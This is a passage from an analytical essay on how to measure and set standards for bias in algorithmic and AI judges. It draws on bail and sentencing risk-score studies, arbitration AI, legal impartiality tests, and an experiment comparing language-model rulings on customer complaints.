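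The simulations also suggest that strict adherence would have slightly widened racial disparities, though this result was not robust. In practice, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, but could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the score, both because Black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. This difference in leniency is much harder to defend than leniency to the young, because race is not a lawful reason for a lighter sentence.

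Virginia might have come closer to its original goal if judges had strictly followed the tool. According to *Man and machine*, a later simulation by Stevenson and Doleac suggests that this would have reduced incarceration and shortened sentences, but slightly increased reoffending. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

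### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Virginia's guidelines used a separate score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for those at high risk, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges some protection from political blame. Locking someone up unnecessarily brings a judge less blame than releasing someone who reoffends, but a low score lets her share the blame for the release.

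*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found stronger evidence for this idea in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it did not change how it calculated risk.

Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 percent for defendants covered by the recommendation. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of this increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributed an increase of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation itself in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Leniency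 also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors, even though judges could have learned little about them from a risk score.

A simple model shows how blame could produce this result. Suppose a judge requires money bail when:

risk of misconduct × blame if it happens > cost of money bail

If she estimates the risk at 20 percent, the blame is 10 units and the cost is 1.5, the left side is 2 and she requires bail. If the recommendation halves the blame to 5, the left side falls to 1 and she doesn't require bail, even though her estimate of the risk is still 20 percent.

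Albright's data fit this model but don't prove it. Judges may also have inferred from the recommendation how much risk the state was willing to accept, which could change their decisions even if they had no fear of blame. Under either explanation, two courts using the same risk score can reach different decisions because only one adds a recommendation. A court that tests only the accuracy of the score will miss this effect.

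### Whether people find the decision fair

Giving a human the last word may make a machine more acceptable without making its decisions better. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. A human made some decisions, an algorithm made others, and in the rest a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

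People considered the algorithm less fair than the human, which gives some support to Lord Sumption's prediction that people would be less willing to accept losing a case if a machine decided it. Even minimal human review removed the difference, except among Black liberals, for whom it only reduced it.

These ratings measure people's opinions of a procedure, not whether its decisions were biased. A brief review reassured people even though a careful one is more likely to catch mistakes, so Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. A court could therefore gain public trust by adding a judge who approves everything. Trust matters to courts, but it isn't evidence that the machine or the judge has corrected the other's bias.

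### Who corrects whom

Supporters of these systems often promise that the judge and the machine will correct each other's biases. Each can correct the other, but under different conditions.

If a judge misjudges facts that are on file and defers to the machine's score in those cases, she should make fewer errors when she sees the score. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the score more often when she saw it, but the researchers could not detect a fall in errors. As far as they could tell, the decisions she changed were wrong about as often as they were right.

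A judge corrects the algorithm when she has relevant information that it lacks. Her overrides should then lead to less misconduct than following the algorithm would at the same release rate, as they did for about a tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. She may also correct it by pursuing a lawful aim that the score leaves out, as judges did with young offenders in Virginia. Data on reoffending will make this kind of correction look like a mistake, so an evaluator also needs to know her reasons and whether the law allows them.

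Combining a human judge with a machine sometimes creates a bias that the machine didn't have. Suppose a risk score recommends detaining 40 of 100 people in each of two groups, and those 40 are equally risky in both groups. The judge releases 16 of the 40 in Group 1 but only 8 in Group 2, so she detains 24 people in Group 1 and 32 in Group 2. An audit of the score would find no disparity, and an audit of her overall override rate would show only that she is more lenient than the score. The evaluator has to compare her overrides for people with the same recommendation in each group, then look for lawful differences in their cases that could explain the gap.

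To see whether the machine's advice changes judges' decisions, a court could ask them to record a provisional decision before they see the advice. It should still withhold the advice in a random share of cases, because a judge who has already written down a decision may be less willing to change it.

The field studies above tested scores and short recommendations. The American Arbitration Association's system instead gives the arbitrator a complete draft award, which may be more persuasive than a score and takes more effort to reject. The association could measure the draft's influence by having some arbitrators decide without it and comparing their awards with those of arbitrators who saw it.

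## Writing a standard that an AI judge can meet

A court or arbitration body that wants to adopt an AI judge has to say beforehand how it will check for bias. "Unbiased" is too vague to be the standard, and some obvious definitions of it set a test that no system could pass, while others would let a useless system pass.

### No bias, or less than the judges on every measure

An AI judge cannot meet a demand for no bias at all in most bail courts, because the usual measures of group disparity conflict. No test could confirm that it had met the demand, either. If researchers changed the defendant's occupation in 300 cases, a system that changes its verdict in 1 percent of such cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no change (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The demand makes sense only for inputs a designer can leave out. For example, anyone can check that race is not among the nine facts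 used by the Public Safety Assessment, though those facts may differ by race.

A court could instead require the machine to show less bias than the court's judges on every measure. The impossibility results allow this, because although some gaps must remain, a more accurate machine can have smaller ones. The invented bail judge saw 100 white defendants, 30 of whom would have committed misconduct if released, and 100 Black defendants, 40 of whom would have. The table compares her with an invented machine and with a lottery that jails 24 people from each group.

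| White, Black | Judge | Machine | Lottery (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10%, 15% | 9%, 12% | 24%, 24% |
| False negative rate | 60%, 50% | 50%, 48% | 76%, 76% |
| Positive predictive value | 63%, 69% | 71%, 75% | 30%, 40% |
| Wrong decisions out of 200 | 54 | 47 | 84 |

The machine has a smaller gap than the human judge on all three measures and makes fewer mistakes. A court that found such a machine would have no reason to prefer the judge on grounds of bias.

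But the lottery has smaller gaps in error rates than the machine. If the court's judges had been more erratic, their gaps would have been closer to the lottery's, and the machine would have failed the test because the judges were bad at their job. There is also no limit to the number of measures a standard could include. Suppose a machine is better on ten measures, and each comparison has a 90 percent chance of showing it. If the comparisons are independent, the machine has only a 35 percent chance of passing all ten.

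### One declared measure, with the other errors stated

A more practical standard would require the machine to beat the judges on whichever measure the court considers most important for the decision, without making more than a stated number of other mistakes. That limit is essential because a court that looked only at the gap in false positive rates would have to choose the lottery. Allowing no more than the judge's 54 wrong decisions would rule the lottery out.

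The court has to name the measure of bias before anyone runs the test, because a company that tests first can usually find some measure on which its product looks less biased than human judges. People will still disagree about which gaps are unjust, but they can see which measure the court chose and object to it.

This standard requires a known right answer, so it suits predicting missed hearings much better than setting prison terms. Where nobody can say what the right answer was, a court can instead test the AI judge by changing the facts of a case and checking whether the result changes. The court can list in advance which facts must affect the result and which must not.

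A system can pass the test and still be biased by something that isn't on the list, such as a defendant's dialect. The test would also miss a disparity that comes from a fact the law allows a judge to consider, such as a criminal record that partly reflects where police patrol.

### Decisions that the parties can contest

Another proposal is to let the parties inspect and challenge a decision. This can catch mistakes that nobody thought to list, such as a misread invoice. It doesn't measure bias, though, because a party sees only one case. A small builder who loses to a large developer can't tell from a single award whether the system favours large companies.

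The American Arbitration Association lets the parties correct its AI system's summaries, but doesn't show them the draft award or the system's analysis of the key issues. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment and disclose which AI tools they use. This disclosure tells a party that the arbitrator used AI, but doesn't include the AI's recommendations.

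A Canadian court set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award has no obvious mistake, such as an invented case. It would help to keep the AI's draft so that a reviewing court could compare it with the award. But a match wouldn't prove that the arbitrator relied on AI too heavily, since the arbitrator may have approved the draft unchanged because it was right.

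A court therefore needs to declare which measure it will use when there is a target, and to test the AI judge on cases with altered facts when there isn't one. In both situations, people also need a right to contest the decision. That right can't replace testing, because it only helps a losing party who notices that something went wrong and can afford to pursue it.

### What the law asks of human judges

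None of the main legal tests of impartiality requires a judge to be free of statistical bias. The European Court of Human Rights applies two tests, which it set out in *Piersack v Belgium* (1982). Under the subjective test, the court considers whether the judge was actually prejudiced, and presumes that he was not until someone proves otherwise. Under the objective test, it considers whether there were enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about his impartiality. Piersack won on the objective test because the judge who presided at his murder trial had earlier headed the section of the prosecutor's office that dealt with his case. Piersack did not have to show that this had affected the trial.

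English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias, a test that the House of Lords settled in *Porter v Magill* (2001). In the United States, a federal judge must withdraw from any case in which the judge's "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". The Supreme Court held in *Liteky v United States* (1994) that a judge's rulings alone almost never justify disqualification.

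A judge whose prison sentences were always four months too long would pass all of these tests, because they concern the judge's attitude to the parties and connections with them, while appeal courts deal with ordinary mistakes. An AI judge could therefore meet the legal standard of impartiality and still have a large systematic error.

Each test would work differently for a machine. Courts presume that a judge is impartial partly because judges take an oath and answer for their conduct. Software does neither, so its supplier should have to produce evidence of its impartiality. The closest thing to evidence of personal prejudice in a machine is a result that changes with the identity of a party. The Supreme Court's caution about treating rulings as evidence of bias also has less force. A single ruling is weak evidence of a human judge's motives because nobody can rerun the case with a different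 defendant. Rerunning the case is possible with a machine, which makes its rulings the best evidence available.

The objective test carries over most easily, because it concerns the decider's circumstances. For a machine, those include who built it, whose past cases it learned from and who chose the version in use. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment that shows how much the version can matter. Researchers from Kleros, a company that settles disputes using randomly selected online jurors, gave language models 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The models had the same instructions and rules as the human jurors.

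| Model | Customer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Claude Opus 4.7 came closer to the human jurors' results than ChatGPT did. The two versions of Claude gave different rulings in 11 cases, and in ten of them the newer version ruled for the company where the older one had ruled for the customer. If the changes had been random, a split that uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The newer version required more proof from customers. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version ruled for the customer. The newer one also found Lemon's defence weak, but still required the customer to prove the claim.

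A fair-minded observer could not infer bias from a company winning 94 cases out of 99, since most of the complaints may have been poor. But if the observer learned that the company had tried both versions and written the more favourable one into its contracts, they would see a real possibility of bias, even if each ruling was legally defensible. The Kleros researchers recommend disclosing the version and using panels of several models. Disclosure is clearly right, but panels would help less than the researchers suggest if the models share the same leanings, and Kleros has a commercial interest in panels.

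The European Union's AI Act is closer to a standard written for machines. It classes as high-risk any system meant to help a court or arbitrator interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, declare how accurate the system is, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Act doesn't set a maximum level of bias or require a comparison with human judges. As adopted in 2024, it applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these systems to December 2027 at the latest, so a court or supplier has to check which timetable is in force.

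### A complete claim

A claim that an AI judge is less biased can be tested once it fills all the blanks in a sentence like this:

On [which cases], [the system], used [how], shows less [sense of bias] than [whom], measured against [which target], with [what change in other errors].

For a pretrial risk score, the standard might read: "In New York City bail hearings, a court that always followed the score would have a smaller racial gap in release rates than the city's judges have, among defendants who would behave the same way if released. It would also release the same share of defendants as the judges do, with no more misconduct. Both comparisons count a missed hearing or a new arrest as misconduct."

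This version was false for the machine-learning model that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tested, which had a larger gap than the judges. Their later, corrected score removed the gap, but they compared its accuracy with an uncorrected score's, not the judges', so the result supports a different claim. If judges may override the score, the claim changes again, and only a study of the judges' final decisions can test it.

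A complete claim about the association's AI Arbitrator might be: "In two-party construction disputes decided on documents, human arbitrators who revise the system's draft issue awards that depend less on the parties' size and reputation than the awards of arbitrators who work without it. The awards made with the system also match the independent view of three experienced construction lawyers at least as often."

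The American Arbitration Association has reported savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. The time saving is smaller than it first projected. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) reports that the association expected cases that usually take 60 to 75 days to take 30 to 45, a cut of at least 40 percent. The association's June 2026 statement, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, lists neutrality first among the values that make arbitration credible and acknowledges that speed alone is not the measure of success.

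Feiner reports the association's remark that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human. This is the closest thing to a figure on quality, and it is reassuring about gross errors, but it doesn't rule out bias. Suppose two human arbitrators decide the same 100 disputes and disagree in 20, each favouring the builder in ten of those. The AI also disagrees with one of them in 20 disputes, but it favours the property owner in all 20. The rate of disagreement is the same, yet builders would win 20 fewer cases under the AI than under either arbitrator.

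Better evidence may exist. In *The surprising case for AI judges*, a February 2026 interview in The Verge, Bridget McCormack, then the association's chief executive, said that the law professor John Choi had tested the system against a human baseline with "excellent" results. The results were still unpublished, and the system had received only one case. If Choi compared the system with several arbitrators who had decided the same files independently, his results could supply a target and an error rate. To show whether the parties' size or reputation affected the decisions, he would also have had to vary them.

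A competitor has published more, but not about bias. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) tested their own system, Arbitrus.ai, on 100 hypothetical disputes and found no invented material, no incomplete answers and two cited sources that did not support the point being made. An award could pass all three checks and still favour the larger company.

### Whether the right result is enough

Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* raises an objection that would apply even to a system that satisfied a complete claim. He imagines a Martian who can predict every word of a human judge's ruling from the positions of particles, and a "syntax monster" who can do the same from patterns in earlier texts. Each becomes a judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, as a good human judge would have. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that the particles or the words were arranged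 in a certain way, which gives him no reason to pay.

Afrouzi thinks that every AI system built on data is in the monster's position. He doesn't object to the monster replacing an economist, because a market forecast only has to be accurate. But he argues that a legal decision must also rest on something that at least tries to justify it. He makes this requirement very easy to meet, so that even a judge who applies a rule mechanically or a tyrant who acts on a whim satisfies it.

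The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that an AI judge need only write persuasive reasons, whether or not they produced the decision. Afrouzi answers that reasons added afterwards are not the basis of the ruling. His best argument is that when the law supports more than one result, a result is right partly because a court reached it by weighing reasons, so a result that a machine merely predicts lacks part of what would make it right.

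The argument depends on whether AI systems only predict what people would say. Afrouzi says that human reasoning cannot be reduced to the activity of brain cells, but he reduces an AI's reasoning to correlations. A defender of AI judges could reply that "following a rule" may describe what a trained network does at a higher level, just as it does for a brain. Developers also train many current models by rewarding correct answers, which is different from imitating human text. Experiments cannot settle this, because Afrouzi assumes from the start that the machine's results are perfect.

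Afrouzi accepts that juries are a difficult case, because they decide serious charges without giving reasons. He considers the reply that juries settle questions of fact, which may not need this kind of justification. That would let a machine decide facts too. He also does not object to breathalysers, because the law sets the requirement and the device only supplies a reading. A risk score that a judge considers along with other evidence seems closer to a breathalyser than to a judge. A draft award is closer to a judge, and Afrouzi warns that an overworked reviewer will be tempted to approve whatever justification the machine has written.

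Researchers can test part of Afrouzi's concern. If an award says that a builder lost because notice came two days late, they can make the notice three days earlier and run the case again. If the builder still loses, the date did not decide the case. Human judges can fail this test too, and the federal judges in the war crimes appeal may have done so if unspoken sympathy swayed them. Passing the test would not satisfy Afrouzi, but it would show a losing party that the stated reason made a difference.

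### Who makes the choices, and who can check them

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to the promise of objectivity itself. They write about American judges who ask language models what ordinary words in a law mean. In one case, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" her. Judge Kevin Newsom asked three models what the phrase meant, and their answers consistently defined it as requiring tangible force.

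Supporters of this practice hope that it will leave less room for a judge's own preferences. Pruss and Allen reply that if every judge used the same model and the same question, the judges might become more consistent, but their preferences would be replaced by those of the people who chose the training data, the design and the wording. In their example, two researchers tried several ways of asking a model what counts as a "vehicle" and chose one whose answers resembled those in a survey of people. The survey was the standard because the researchers had decided to treat it as correct. If judges can pick their own model and question, Pruss and Allen expect "LLM shopping", in which judges look for the answer they already want.

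Pruss and Allen are right that a model cannot remove these choices, as the Lemon disputes illustrate. Deciding how much a customer must prove means deciding who should bear the risk of fraud. The answer changed between two versions of Claude without any court or legislature deciding that it should. Pruss and Allen also point out that a judge who decided cases by flipping a coin would remove her own bias completely but still fail to do her job.

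This argument does not fully support Pruss and Allen's conclusion that courts should not use language models for inherently normative tasks such as judging. Human judges make the same choices, often without saying so. Pruss and Allen also recommend making values explicit and choosing them deliberately. A court could do that with a language model by writing the burden of proof into the model's instructions, publishing them, and testing whether the model follows them.

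Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein make the opposing case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argue that a person who discriminates can give an innocent explanation that nobody can disprove, and may sincerely believe it. With an algorithm, investigators can check what it was trained to predict and which facts it uses, then change a fact and see how the output changes. Arnold and colleagues did much of this in New York, tracing a score's racial gap to particular facts and removing the gap.

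The argument is strongest for a formula with a dozen inputs. Nobody can read a language model that way, and its maker may keep the training data secret, which is why Pruss and Allen consider these models more opaque than the dictionaries judges used before. But outsiders can learn a good deal by running cases through a model. The Kleros researchers found the shift between versions of Claude by comparing its answers and stated reasoning on 99 files, without examining its internal workings. A similar check on a human judge is much harder, because she may remember the files.

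A bias that is easier to find is not always easier to correct. Developers can adjust a machine in a day, but the adjustment may break a law against using race, and they could introduce a bias just as quickly. Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that their argument depends on rules that make companies keep their data and open it to investigators. A court has the most power to insist on this before it signs a contract. It can require the supplier to preserve the exact version in use, let outside researchers run altered cases through it, and make no change until the researchers have repeated the tests.
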